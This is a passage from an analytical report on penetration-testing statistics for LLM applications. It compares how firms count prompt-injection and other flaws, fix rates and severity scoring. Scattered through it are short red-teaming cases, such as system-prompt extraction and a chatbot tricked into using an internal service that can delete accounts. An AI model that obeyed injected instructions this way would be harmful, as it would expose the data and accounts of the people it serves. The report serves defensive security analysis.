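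The rate is much less useful as a measurement, because it differs so much between firms. BreachLock's announced rate for AI applications, which Security Magazine repeats, is 28%, but that is a share of findings. BreachLock's chapter on agents gives a share of applications, 42%, which is still less than half of Kroll's rate. Kroll's narrower definition from September 2024 doesn't explain the gap, because every AI application BreachLock tested had a flaw on the OWASP list, so any share of them is in effect a share of applications with LLM findings. A small sample doesn't explain it either, because even 12 out of 13 gives a range that starts at 67%. Kroll may have tested different applications, applications may have been easier to trick in 2024, or Kroll's testers may record milder injections that BreachLock's would leave out.

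None of these rates can show that LLM applications are less secure than web applications, because a web application without a model can't have a prompt injection flaw. A fair comparison needs tests of similar length and a measure that applies to both, such as the share with at least one high-severity flaw of any type. If 92% of LLM applications had a prompt injection flaw, mostly of medium risk, while half of ordinary web applications had a high-severity flaw, the web applications could easily be the more dangerous group.

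A rate without a baseline can also sound alarming when it is normal. Every test in Cobalt's 2025 dataset, whatever the type of software, had at least one reportable flaw. Severity figures need a baseline too. Synack's *The State of Vulnerabilities in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 37% of more than 11,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds from 2024 and 2025 were serious, which is higher than Cobalt's 32% for LLM tests alone. Synack reports 120% growth in its AI and LLM testing, but its summary gives no separate serious share for that work.

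Kroll is well placed to compare LLM applications with other web applications. According to its sales page, it conducts every LLM assessment as part of a web application penetration test, so each report should contain both LLM flaws and conventional ones. Kroll could publish the share of these tests with a high-severity finding, with and without the LLM flaws, beside the share for its web tests of products that contain no model. That would show how much the LLM flaws add to the rate and whether the websites around models are worse than other websites.

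Some firms describe what they find in AI tests without giving a rate. The security consultancy Bishop Fox offered an online session on a year of such work, *Where AI Breaks* (2026), and promised "recurring weak spots" but no percentages. Astra Security's *State of Continuous Pentesting 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 8,000 engagements, reports that two classes of AI vulnerability appeared in the firm's pentests for the first time in 2025. Astra measures them only by their "tracked financial exposure", which it puts at $35,000 out of $2.37 billion for all vulnerabilities. It calls the $35,000 a floor.

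The testing firm SRLabs is unusually explicit about why it gives no rate. Its *AI Security* describes a company's AI assistant that was reachable from the internet and had a debugging mode switched on by mistake. From there, researchers obtained administrator credentials and then the identity tokens the assistant held. They never touched the model, so a survey of prompt injection would have missed the flaw. SRLabs says ordinary mistakes like this one have been the easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested, but it labels the example "One case, not a population" and says its study of how often such mistakes occur is still outstanding. It also counts odd output from a model as a vulnerability only if it leads to a real action or disclosure, a rule that would exclude many of the failures in Zscaler's 100%.

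## Why serious LLM findings are fixed less often

Cobalt is the only one of these firms to publish a fix rate for LLM findings. In its 2026 data, clients had fixed 38.4% of serious LLM findings and 77.3% of serious API findings. Cobalt and outside experts mostly blame the gap on model suppliers, missing skills and haste. But some of it may come from the way Cobalt counts, and that part is easier to estimate.

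### The typical client and the pooled rate

Cobalt also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its serious findings. The gap between this and the 38% for LLM findings does not by itself show that clients who fix nearly everything else give up on AI, because the two figures are calculated differently. Wade Baker, a co-founder of the Cyentia Institute, explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report*, a blog post on the 2026 data, that the 86% is a median across organisations, in which each organisation counts once. The 38% is a pooled rate, the share of all findings that clients have fixed, so an organisation with 30 findings counts for more than one with 7.

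In an invented example with ten clients, six have 7 serious findings each and fix 6 of them, and four have 30 each and fix 12. The typical client fixes 86%, but the pooled rate is 52% (84 of 162). Baker looked for a small group of clients with enormous backlogs and didn't find such a group. The unresolved findings are spread over many organisations. Those that fix only some of their findings tend to have more of them, though the groups overlap a lot.

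The 38.4% is a pooled rate, so the right comparison is the pooled 77.3% for APIs. Cobalt hasn't published the share that the typical LLM client fixes, which could be well above 38%.

Baker describes the pooled fix rate for all tests as about half of *serious* findings, but the Cyentia Institute's summary of the 2026 report gives 52% as the rate for *all* findings. If Baker is right, LLM tests are only about 14 points below the average test. The summary is probably right, since a year earlier clients had fixed 48% of all findings and 69% of serious ones.

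A pooled rate also depends on who the clients are. The Cyentia Institute found that, in the 2025 data, organisations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to resolve serious findings, and those with 100 or fewer took 27. If large companies order most of the LLM tests, some of the gap may reflect how slowly large companies fix findings. Cobalt could check this by comparing each client's LLM and API fix rates.

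### How much the age of the findings explains

LLM findings are newer than most, so clients have had less time to fix them. Suppose clients fix half of the remaining serious findings every 104 days, the half-life in Cobalt's 2025 data. The table compares two groups of 200 findings, both fixed at this rate.

| | Found 104 days ago | Found 312 days ago | Fixed by the day of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
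| API findings | 40 (20 fixed) | 160 (140 fixed) | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| LLM findings | 160 (80 fixed) | 40 (35 fixed) | 115 of 200, or 58% |

The LLM group looks 22 points worse, although its owners are just as quick.

The actual size of this effect depends on how fast LLM testing has grown. If the number of new findings doubles every *D* days and half of the open findings are fixed every 104 days, then findings of age *t* are 2^(−*t*/*D*) times as numerous as today's, and 2^(−*t*/104) of them are still open. Over all ages, the fixed share is *D* ÷ (*D* + 104). Cobalt's counts of 165 and 402 LLM findings, if each covers one year, imply a doubling time of about 284 days and a fixed share of 73%. For the fixed share to be as low as 38.4%, LLM findings would have to double every 65 days, or grow roughly fifty-fold per year.

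Even the 73% probably exaggerates the effect of age, because repairs slow down over time. Cobalt's clients fixed half of their serious findings within 104 days but only 69% in the end. If a quarter of findings never get fixed, and clients fix the others fast enough to have fixed half of the total by day 104, the same growth gives fix rates of 61% for LLM findings and 71% for a type of test with steady volume over five years. On that estimate, age explains about 10 of the 39 percentage points between LLM and API tests, and the rest needs another explanation.

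### Flaws in someone else's model

Most companies that build LLM applications rent the model from a supplier and can't change how it behaves. In Cobalt's April 2026 press release, its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, said the poor fix rate was "largely attributable to issues within LLM models themselves", which security staff often can't fix directly.

This is true of some flaws. If a model readily follows instructions hidden in a document, only its supplier can train it to be more resistant. But the application's owner decides what the model can read and do, and in the same press release Ollmann advises reducing the risk by blocking models' access to data. In Cobalt's four client cases from 2025, the clients could also apply the remedies themselves, such as rate limits and narrower permissions.

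The supplier explanation doesn't fit the numbers well either. Prompt injection makes up about two-fifths of serious LLM findings in Cobalt's 2026 table. Even if clients had fixed none of these, they would have to have fixed 64% of the other serious findings to reach 38.4% overall (38.4 ÷ 59.6), which is still 13 points below the API rate. This is only a rough check, because the table and the fix rate may cover different sets of tests. But on these figures the gap can't all come from prompt injection, let alone from the prompt injections that only a supplier could prevent.

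If dependence on suppliers is the main obstacle to fixing LLM findings, organisations that host their own models should fix more of their findings than others do. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents said their organisation hosted AI models internally, but Cobalt hasn't published fix rates by hosting arrangement.

### Repairs without a recipe

Adrian Furtuna, founder of the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, gives a different explanation in CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026). He says that developers have an established way to fix SQL injection but not LLM flaws, and that the uncertainty delays them even when the severity rating is clear.

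The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The developer sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. This often takes a few lines of code, and it removes the flaw completely.

Prompt injection has no equivalent fix because a language model has no separate channel for instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can mark outside text as data, use a model trained to give priority to the developer's instructions, or try to detect attacks, but each measure only lowers the chance that an attack works. He warns particularly against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

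He recommends limiting what a deceived model can do by lowering its privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An assistant would then have no access to privileged tools while reading a stranger's email. This is good security, but it may remove the feature customers wanted, such as an assistant that reads and pays invoices. The repair therefore needs a product decision, unlike adding a parameterised query, which users would not notice.

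Furtuna's remedies include human approval for high-consequence actions, checks on the model's output before anything acts on it, strict formats for the model's requests to tools, and minimal privileges. These measures aren't yet routine, and it may be unclear who is responsible for them. Benny Lakunishok, who runs the security company Zero Networks, told CSO Online that AI projects usually involve engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams, which slows repairs.

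If developers fix fewer serious LLM findings because they lack a routine for doing so, the fix rate should rise as they gain experience. It rose from 21% to 38.4%, but clients working through a backlog could also have caused this.

### What a retest can confirm

Cobalt checks a fix by having a tester try to reproduce the flaw. This works well for SQL injection, but for prompt injection the result depends on how much effort the tester makes.

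Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, and the client adds a filter that lowers this to 5%. A tester who repeats the attack 10 times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95^10) and marking the finding as fixed. A tester who repeats it 50 times has only an 8% chance of that, and would probably send the finding back even though the client added the same filter.

The client could switch off the model's randomness so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, but the retest would then cover only that prompt. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by a penetration testing manager at the security company NVISO, describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the tests didn't include.

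A retest can therefore close a prompt injection finding, but a quick one can do so while the flaw is still there. A client can close the finding properly by removing the consequence of an injection. For example, a bank can set up its server so that its chatbot can access only the accounts of the customer using it.

A finding may be only partly fixed. A client may follow David C's advice to limit the damage and accept that some risk will always remain. If the tester can still make the model misbehave, the client can settle the finding only by marking it as an accepted risk, which Cobalt seems to count as unfixed. Some of the 61.6% counted as unfixed could therefore be findings that clients have handled about as well as anyone can. Cobalt hasn't said how many were partly fixed.

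### Accepted risks

Clients may also accept a risk because they want to ship the product. In its 2025 LLM report, Cobalt says many organisations do this, consciously or not, when they don't expect a flaw to lead to a breach, a fine or serious damage to their reputation. It adds that, in early 2025, little regulation pushed companies to fix AI flaws. The lack of regulation could matter a lot, since many companies order pentests to satisfy auditors.

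Haste can explain the gap only if clients accept more risk for LLM applications than for other software. Companies hurry ordinary software too, and a pressure that affected all software equally would also lower the fix rate for APIs. Greater acceptance of risk is plausible, since 36% of the security staff in the 2025 survey said that demand for generative AI had outpaced their team's ability to manage its security. It would also be easy to check, because Cobalt's platform stores accepted risks under their own code. If acceptance explains the gap, most open LLM findings should have that code rather than still be waiting for a repair.

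Accepting a risk can also be the right decision, particularly if the tester overstated the severity. Some findings may stay open because the client dropped the product, which is probably more common with experimental AI features than with established websites. Cobalt doesn't say how it counts these findings.

Having too many urgent problems at once seems a less likely cause, even though almost a third of LLM findings are rated serious. Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment?* compares the tenth of Cobalt's clients that fix findings fastest with the slowest tenth, and finds that the share of findings rated serious varies across the whole range in both groups. In one of the fastest organisations, over 60% of findings were serious.

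### Are conventional flaws in LLM applications fixed at normal rates?

The most useful evidence would be separate fix rates for the conventional flaws in LLM applications and the flaws specific to language models, but none of the firms publishes them. Cobalt gives fix rates by type of test and frequencies by type of flaw, but not fix rates by type of flaw.

Cobalt's 2026 figures do limit what the fix rates for LLM-specific and conventional findings could be. About 59% of the serious LLM findings belong to types specific to language models, and the other 41% to types that Cobalt doesn't list. The table assumes that the unlisted findings are all conventional, which is surely not quite true, and shows which pairs of fix rates would produce the overall rate of 38.4%.

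| Fix rate, conventional flaws | Fix rate, LLM-specific flaws |
|---|---|
| 77% (the API rate) | 11% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 38% | 38% |
| 20% | 51% |

In the first row, clients fix ordinary flaws as usual but can fix almost none of the new ones. That would support Ollmann's and Furtuna's explanations, and David C's point that prompt injection can't be removed. In the third row, the type of flaw makes no difference, so the cause must be something about the applications or the people who build them, such as haste or unclear ownership. William Wright, who runs the testing firm Closed Door Security, favours this sort of explanation. He told CSO Online that people without technical knowledge often build these systems with AI coding tools and are then expected to fix them. If he is right, ordinary flaws in these systems, such as SQL injection, should also stay unfixed.

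The 2025 figures give some support to Wright's view. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting made up 29% of all LLM findings in 2024. If they also made up 29% of the serious ones, and clients fixed them at the 73.5% rate that SecurityCareers.help gives for web tests, these repairs alone would come to 21% of serious LLM findings. That is the entire fix rate Cobalt reported, so clients would have fixed none of the other serious findings. Unless testers rated most conventional flaws below high, clients probably left many of them open as well, though a few careless clients could account for much of this.

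However, careless clients may not be unusual in this group. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites because developers have better tools and defaults than they did around 2010. A team that still ships an AI product with a SQL injection flaw may well be slower than average to fix it.

In 2025 Ollmann gave Cobalt's readers several causes for the low fix rate, including inexperience, late involvement of security staff, small budgets and dependence on suppliers. In the 2026 press release he put most of the blame on the models.

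### Why repairs seemed to get slower

The time to resolve serious LLM findings rose from 19 days to 36 between the two reports. Joe Brinkley, writing for Cobalt, says this is because clients used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on those that need redesign or help from a supplier. He says the rise reflects "expanding ambition and maturity, not declining performance".

He may be right, since difficult repairs do raise the time to resolve. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* points out that a company can improve its time to resolve by fixing the easy problems and leaving the hard ones open, so fixing the hard ones should make it worse. But the figure would also rise if clients took twice as long to fix the same kinds of flaws, so we can't tell from it whether the repairs were harder or the clients were slower.

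The median time to resolve can also rise simply because the count is taken later. Suppose a test finds eight serious flaws. The client fixes one after 2 days, one after 36 days and one after 200 days, and never fixes the other five. On day 100, the fix rate is 25% and the median time to resolve is 19 days. A year later, the fix rate is 38% and the median is 36 days, although the client has become neither more ambitious nor slower. A long repair can't appear in the data until enough time has passed, and Cobalt's 2025 LLM data were mostly recent. The 2026 data probably include all the earlier LLM tests, so some of the actual rise must have come from this effect.

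Cobalt also interprets the time taken to resolve findings inconsistently. Across all tests, the median for serious findings fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024, and the 2025 report treated this as an improvement. For LLM tests, Cobalt took the shorter time of 19 days as a sign that clients were avoiding hard problems, and the longer time of 36 days as a sign of progress. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but the time to resolve can't be used as evidence without the fix rate and the types of flaw involved.

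The half-life, which also counts open findings, would be better evidence. The Cyentia Institute calculates it with survival analysis. For each age, it works out what share of the findings still open at that age is fixed next. A finding that is 50 days old and still open counts as open for those 50 days and then drops out of the calculation, instead of being left out entirely or treated as never fixed. This also removes most of the distortion caused by recent findings.

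The median time to resolve and the half-life can be very far apart. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, also by Baker, gives a median of 67 days for all findings in the 2025 report but a half-life of 3.2 years, because clients never fixed more than half of the findings. Clients have so far fixed a smaller share of their serious LLM findings than of all findings in that dataset, so a median of 36 days could easily accompany a half-life of more than a year.

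## How severity is decided, and why the firms' figures do not line up

The firms that have published figures all report that LLM applications do badly in tests, but they count different things and compare against different baselines.

| Dataset | What the firm counts | LLM figure | Same firm's baseline | Missing from its public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt 2025 | Findings rated serious | 32% | 13% (all tests) | Number of LLM tests; findings per LLM test |
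| Cobalt 2026 | Findings rated serious | 32% | 12% (all tests) | Number of LLM tests; findings per LLM test |
| CyberCX 2026 | Tests with at least one severe finding | 50% | 26% (web tests) | Number of AI tests; severe findings per AI test |
| BreachLock 2026 | Findings rated critical or high | 12.7% | About 0.9% (all tests, estimated) | Number of AI tests; the same rate for web tests |
| Kroll 2024 | Assessments with a prompt injection flaw | 92% | None | Number of assessments; how many flaws were high and how many medium |

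### Converting Cobalt's figures into CyberCX's

Cobalt and CyberCX are the easiest pair to compare. If Cobalt's shares of findings could be converted to shares of tests, they should be close to CyberCX's 26% and 50%.

The conversion needs the number of findings per test, and the only public figure is a median of six, reported second-hand by SecurityCareers.help. The same page describes Cobalt's 13% as a share of findings excluding informational ones. Cobalt's own summaries don't mention this exclusion, and it is unclear whether the median of six also leaves out informational findings.

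If every test produced six findings, each with an independent 12% chance of being serious, 54% of tests would contain at least one serious finding (1 − 0.88^6). For LLM tests, with a 32% chance per finding, the figure would be 90% (1 − 0.68^6). Both figures are about twice those CyberCX reports. CyberCX's 2025 rate for all tests, 29%, is a closer match for Cobalt's baseline than the web rate, but it is still far below 54%.

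The main reason for the mismatch is that severe findings tend to occur together in the same tests. CyberCX's 2024 data had about ten findings per test, one in ten of them severe. If severe findings were independent, roughly 65% of tests would have had at least one, but only 32.7% did. Since there was about one severe finding per test on average, the tests that had any must have had around three each. The *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* summary gives a similar average of three to four, though the comparison is approximate because CyberCX changed how it counts combined engagements between the two editions.

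Clustering is unsurprising, because a developer who forgets an access check on one page has probably forgotten it on others. A tester who gets past the login can also reach flaws behind it.

If Cobalt's serious findings also come in groups of three, its figures are much closer to CyberCX's. Cobalt averages six findings per test, and 12% of them are serious. That makes 0.72 serious findings per test, so 24% of tests would have any, which is close to CyberCX's baseline. Its LLM tests average 1.92 serious findings, so 64% would have any. That is higher than CyberCX's 50% for AI tests, but CyberCX probably ran so few of them that its true rate could be nearly as high as 64%. The gap would also close if Cobalt's LLM tests averaged 4.7 findings instead of six. BreachLock's AI tests average roughly one serious finding per application, so about a third would have any under the same assumption.

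These conversions depend on the groups of three, which come from ordinary tests and may not hold for LLM tests. The next table shows how much the answer can vary without that assumption. For 100 tests with six findings each, it gives the fewest and the most tests that the serious findings could be spread across.

| | Serious findings | Fewest tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, 12% serious | 72 | 12 | 72 |
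| LLM tests, 32% serious | 192 | 32 | 100 |

The two ranges overlap. Half the tests in each group could contain a serious finding, if the affected LLM tests had almost four each and the other affected tests had one or two. Cobalt's ratio of 2.7 therefore does not show that an LLM application is 2.7 times as likely to have a serious flaw. LLM applications with serious flaws may instead have more of them than other affected applications do, and Cobalt could check this in its records.

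CyberCX's data also show how much minor findings can lower the share rated severe. In its external network tests, faulty domain settings and weak or outdated encryption make up 43.6% of findings but under 1% of the severe ones, according to the same summary. If CyberCX stopped recording these two categories, the severe share for those tests would rise by a factor of almost 1.8 without any change in security.

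### How a tester arrives at a rating

One of the two common ways to rate a flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that gives a score from 0 to 10. The tester answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over the internet, whether it needs a login, and how badly it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score. In version 3.1, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

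The other way is to multiply likelihood by impact. Cobalt's *Severity Levels* explains that its testers do this, following a method published by OWASP. Likelihood covers the skill an attacker needs, how easy the attack is, and whether instructions for it are already in circulation. Impact covers lost data and downtime but also money and reputation. The product runs from 1 to 25, which implies that each part gets a mark from 1 to 5:

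- Critical: 25
- High: 16 to 24
- Medium: 5 to 15
- Low: 2 to 4
- Informational: 1

Only four of the 25 possible pairs of marks reach 16, those in which both marks are 4 or 5. This fits Cobalt's definition of a serious finding, but it also means that a single mark can change the rating. A flaw with likelihood 5 and impact 3 scores 15 and is medium, while one with likelihood 5 and impact 4 scores 20 and is serious.

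Most people can type a sentence into a chatbot, so likelihood is usually high for prompt injection, and severity depends almost entirely on the impact rating. Many conventional flaws take more skill or luck to exploit, and the lower likelihood keeps them at medium even if the impact would be large. The scale may therefore produce more serious findings in LLM tests even if no tester is biased. It is debatable whether this is a distortion, since a flaw that anyone can exploit is worse.

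Cobalt's testers also record a CVSS score, and Cobalt warns that the two ratings can differ because CVSS doesn't initially account for the client's business.

The other firms give less detail. CyberCX rates findings on five levels, which it groups as severe (critical and high) or non-severe, but its public material doesn't include the criteria. BreachLock's account of its methods doesn't include a rating scheme. The firm notes that many medium findings in retail would be critical if an attacker combined them with others, so it evidently rates at least some flaws individually. Kroll rates prompt injection as high, medium or low risk. Another firm might rate any of these flaws a level higher or lower.

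CyberCX measures the share of tests with at least one severe finding, which can change a lot if testers rate findings one level higher or lower. In 2025, 29.0% of its tests had a severe finding and 28.4% had only low or informational ones. In the remaining 43% or so, the worst finding was presumably medium. If other testers had rated one medium finding as high in a fifth of those tests, the share with a severe finding would have been about 37.5% instead of 29%.

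### Why LLM flaws fit the scales badly

Rating scales were designed for software that does the same thing every time. CVSS rates attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A prompt injection that works once in 20 attempts doesn't fit either category well. Any single attempt will probably fail for reasons the attacker can't control. But if the attempts are independent, a script that makes 90 of them has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^90), and it might take only a few minutes. Testers will choose "high" if they think about one attempt and "low" if they think about the script, which can change the score by nearly two points.

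Impact is even harder to rate. A CVSS base score is meant to describe a flaw wherever the product is installed, with a separate adjustment for the local setting. But the impact of an LLM flaw depends almost entirely on its setting, as Kroll's client cases show. The tester has to find out what else the model can access to give a meaningful rating, and a short test may not leave time for that.

These attacks also combine flaws. Kroll describes a chatbot that sends invitations through an internal service, which can also delete accounts and change people's roles. An attack on it needs both an injection and the excess access. In a test with four other, minor findings, the serious share would be 20% (1 of 5) if the tester recorded the whole chain as one critical finding. It would be 17% (1 of 6) if the tester recorded a medium finding for the injection and a high one for the excess access, and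 33% (2 of 6) if both were recorded as high. None of the firms has published a rule for recording such chains.

Severity also depends on whether a scale counts harmful content. CVSS measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an offensive or age-inappropriate answer would probably score close to zero. The same answer could score high on Cobalt's scale, which counts damage to reputation. Kroll likewise treats harmful text as a business risk, including instructions for illegal activities and negative remarks about the company that runs the model. The categories in Cobalt's 2025 LLM report mix AI safety with security. Cobalt lists insecure output handling as a safety problem when it leads to harmful content, and its published percentages don't separate chatbots that wrote something unpleasant from applications that ran a script the model had produced.

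### One leak under three schemes

Most firms report cases in which an assistant reveals its system prompt. The table below shows ratings for an invented example, a chatbot on a public website that reveals its instructions to anyone who asks in the right way. The third scheme comes from OWASP's own Risk Rating Methodology, which Cobalt adapted. Likelihood and impact are each rated low, medium or high, and a grid then combines the two into a severity rating.

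| What the instructions contain | CVSS 3.1 | Cobalt's scale | OWASP's own grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice and greetings | 0.0, none | 5 × 1 = 5, medium | Medium |
| Internal rules on discounts | 5.3, medium | 5 × 3 = 15, medium | High |
| A working database password | 7.5 to 9.8, high or critical | 5 × 5 = 25, critical | Critical |

The first row is the strangest. Leaking the fact that a chatbot has been told to be cheerful harms nobody, and CVSS gives the leak no score. But a scale that multiplies ease of exploitation by impact rates any flaw that anyone can exploit as at least medium, however small the impact. A sensible tester would probably ignore the arithmetic and call the leak informational.

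Only the second row affects the statistics. Cobalt and OWASP start from the same method and the same judgement of high likelihood and medium impact, but the leak is high on OWASP's grid and medium on Cobalt's, so it counts as a serious finding only under OWASP's. If the tester thinks publication of the discount rules would badly embarrass the company, impact rises to 4 and the leak is serious on Cobalt's scale too.

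The third row gives a range of CVSS scores because the score depends on how far the tester goes. Reading the password is a loss of confidential information and scores 7.5. If the tester logs in with it and finds that the account can also change and delete data, the score is 9.8.

If the trick works only some of the time and the tester decides that this makes the attack complex, the CVSS scores fall to 3.7 for the discount rules and to between 5.9 and 8.1 for the password. The discount rules can therefore be rated low, medium or high, depending on the scheme and on that debatable decision.

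Real testers seem to rate leaks like these differently. Cobalt counts leaked system prompts as sensitive information disclosure, and its testers rated 28% of findings in that category serious. Some of the variation in ratings surely reflects differences in what leaked.

### Whether assessors agree

Researchers have tested how consistently people apply CVSS to ordinary flaws, where the conventions are much older. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 people who use the system. They answered some of its questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw, including the top three on a well-known list of dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% rated the severity of the same vulnerabilities differently than they had the first time.

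The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating. Each person rated more than one flaw, so the share of individual ratings that changed was presumably lower. The participants also worked from written descriptions, whereas a pentester has spent days with the application. Still, if experienced users don't agree with their own earlier ratings of textbook flaws, there is little reason to expect two firms to agree about prompt injection.

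There is less research on scoring attacks against language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 attacks from research papers. They had three language models score each attack under several existing schemes, including CVSS, and averaged the three scores. The averages hardly varied between attacks, and they concluded that many of the schemes' questions don't distinguish between such attacks. The study doesn't measure whether human scorers agree. It may also understate the variation in severity, because averaging smooths out differences and because attacks in research papers usually aren't aimed at a particular business application, which is where much of the difference in impact comes from.

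OWASP has been drafting its own scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), mainly for autonomous agents. It starts from a CVSS score and adds an assessment of ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and the unpredictability of its behaviour. Assessors mark each feature as absent, partial or full. The score therefore accounts for the model's connections, which CVSS base scores leave out, but it also adds ten judgements on which assessors can disagree. If each feature is worth up to one point, and one assessor marks four features a step higher than another but agrees on the rest, their scores for that part will differ by two points.

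Disagreement between testers can raise the share of findings rated serious even if they are equally likely to rate too high or too low, because most findings are not serious and there are more to push up than down. Suppose that 12% of LLM findings really are serious, the same as the baseline, and that testers misrate 10% of the serious findings and 10% of the rest. They would report 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1, or about 20%, as serious. To report 32%, they would have to misrate 26% of each group. That seems too many, because many low findings would have to be rated two levels too high. But LLM ratings very likely contain some extra noise, which would widen the gap with the baseline even if no tester tended to rate too high or too low.

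### How much over-rating would erase the gap

In Cobalt's 2026 figures, 32% of LLM findings are serious, against 12% for all tests. If the true LLM share were also 12%, testers would have had to overstate the severity of 20 of every 32 serious findings, or 63%. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the range is 60% to 65%. Using the 2025 baseline of 13% instead gives 59%. If the 402 findings in Cobalt's breakdown by type are typical, about 129 are rated serious, and about 81 of those would have to be medium or lower.

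This calculation keeps the downgraded findings in the total. If they were content problems that didn't belong in a security test, they would drop out of the total too, and 71% of the serious findings would have to be removed.

It seems unlikely that ratings are wrong on that scale and almost always in the same direction, and the breakdown by type makes it less likely still. The LLM-specific types that Cobalt lists contribute about 19 of the 32 percentage points. If testers had overstated every one of those findings, 13% of LLM findings would still be serious, slightly more than the baseline. So over-rating could erase the gap only if it also affected most of the conventional flaws, or if the types that Cobalt doesn't list include many LLM-specific ones.

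A smaller error is quite plausible and would matter less. If a quarter of the serious LLM findings should have been rated medium, the true share would be 24%, twice the baseline instead of 2.7 times. Testers may also rate an injection too low when the model has access they haven't discovered.

CyberCX's gap is harder to explain this way. For the rate to fall from 50% to 26%, 48% of the AI tests with a severe finding would have to lose all their severe findings. If each AI test with a severe finding had three, and each finding had the same independent chance of being overstated, that chance would have to be 78%, because 0.78^3 is about 0.48. If most of them had only one, the chance would have to be nearer 48%.

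Cobalt could check its severity ratings without repeating any tests. Its testers now record a CVSS score beside each rating, so it could publish the share of findings that are serious under each scheme, for both LLM and web tests. CVSS doesn't count embarrassment or lost business, so if the LLM share fell much further than the web share under CVSS, much of the gap between them would come from judgements about impact. Cobalt could also have a second tester re-rate the roughly 130 serious findings without seeing the first rating. That would estimate the share that were overstated to within 8 or 9 percentage points, easily enough to tell 63% from 25%.

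## Which clients are tested, and what testers can find

Even if all testers rated severity the same way, the published rates would cover only products whose owners ordered a test, and only the flaws testers found in the time they had.

### Who orders a test

A company that pays for a test has a security budget and someone who worries about security, so its products are probably safer than those of a company that doesn't. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, about a third of respondents said their organisation did not regularly test its generative AI products. If a third of all products were untested, and testers would find a serious flaw in 50% of the tested products and 70% of the others, the overall rate would be 57%, but testing firms would report 50%.

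The untested share may be larger than a third, because answers to such surveys depend on who is asked. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed.

Other reasons for ordering a test push the rates up. A company whose model can release money or health data has more reason to pay for a test, and flaws in its product do more damage. Some clients order a test because they already have doubts. One of Kroll's retail clients had a third party build a chatbot linked to its customer database, and wanted Kroll to look for gaps before the launch. A serious flaw in such a product counts in the statistics even though no customer has used it yet. None of the firms separates tests before launch from tests of live products.

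It is hard to tell whether careful buyers or risky products affect the rates more. The comparison with web applications, though, depends only on how the two groups of buyers differ. Many companies order web tests to satisfy auditors, but little regulation pushed them towards LLM tests in early 2025, so those that ordered one were probably more careful than the average buyer of a web test. If so, the gap between LLM and web products in the wider market is larger than the published one.

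### First tests against retests

The age of the products has the opposite effect. As with CyberCX's customers, the owners of established websites have often fixed some of the worst flaws after earlier tests, but most LLM products are too new for that.

Newness could explain the whole gap between CyberCX's rates of 50% for AI tests and 26% for web tests only if the great majority of web tests were repeats. Suppose that a first test of a website also finds a severe flaw 50% of the time, and a repeat test does so 20% of the time. If four out of five web tests are repeats, the web rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20%, or 26%, which matches CyberCX's figure even though new websites are as bad as new AI systems. If only half of the web tests were repeats, repeat tests would have to find a severe flaw just 2% of the time, which is hard to believe.

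Retesting also lowers the serious share, because clients fix serious findings more often than minor ones. In Cobalt's 2025 data, clients had fixed 69% of serious findings and 48% of all findings, which implies about 45% of minor ones. At those rates, if an application's first report has a serious share of 32%, developers add no new flaws, and each later test records whatever is still open, the serious share falls to 21% in the second test and 13% in the third. Cobalt's baseline that year was also 13%.

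In real products, developers keep adding code, and testers don't necessarily record old flaws again. Testers who can see past findings skip the known issues and go deeper into the application's logic, according to Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities*, a press release about a survey of its testers. Leaving out old minor findings and spending the time on complex flaws would raise the serious share of repeat tests. Retesting should still lower the serious-test rate, but it could raise or lower Cobalt's serious share.

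### What the client leaves out

A test limited to the AI feature leaves out minor web findings, which raises the share of findings rated serious, as in the earlier example of ten findings against three. OWASP's draft verification standard for LLM applications can lead to the same result. It covers only the use and integration of the model and leaves general web security to a separate standard, according to LLMSVS's *Assessment and Certification*. Under the draft standard, reports should state what they exclude, but yearly percentages omit those statements.

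Missing minor findings could raise the serious share from 12% to Cobalt's 32% by themselves only if testers left out five of every eight findings, all of them minor. A typical report would then shrink from six findings to about two. That could happen in a test of a chat box, but it doesn't fit the second-hand report that Cobalt's AI tests found more vulnerabilities than any other type of test.

A narrow scope can also hide serious flaws. Kroll tested a health insurance app whose chatbot asked users questions and then generated a personalised brochure. The chatbot strayed beyond the health guidance it was meant to give, which anyone testing the conversation would notice. Kroll's testers also generated a brochure containing malicious code that an attacker could have used to steal health data. A tester hired to examine only the conversation might never have tested the brochure file. So a narrow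 scope tends to raise the serious share while lowering the number of serious flaws found and the serious-test rate.

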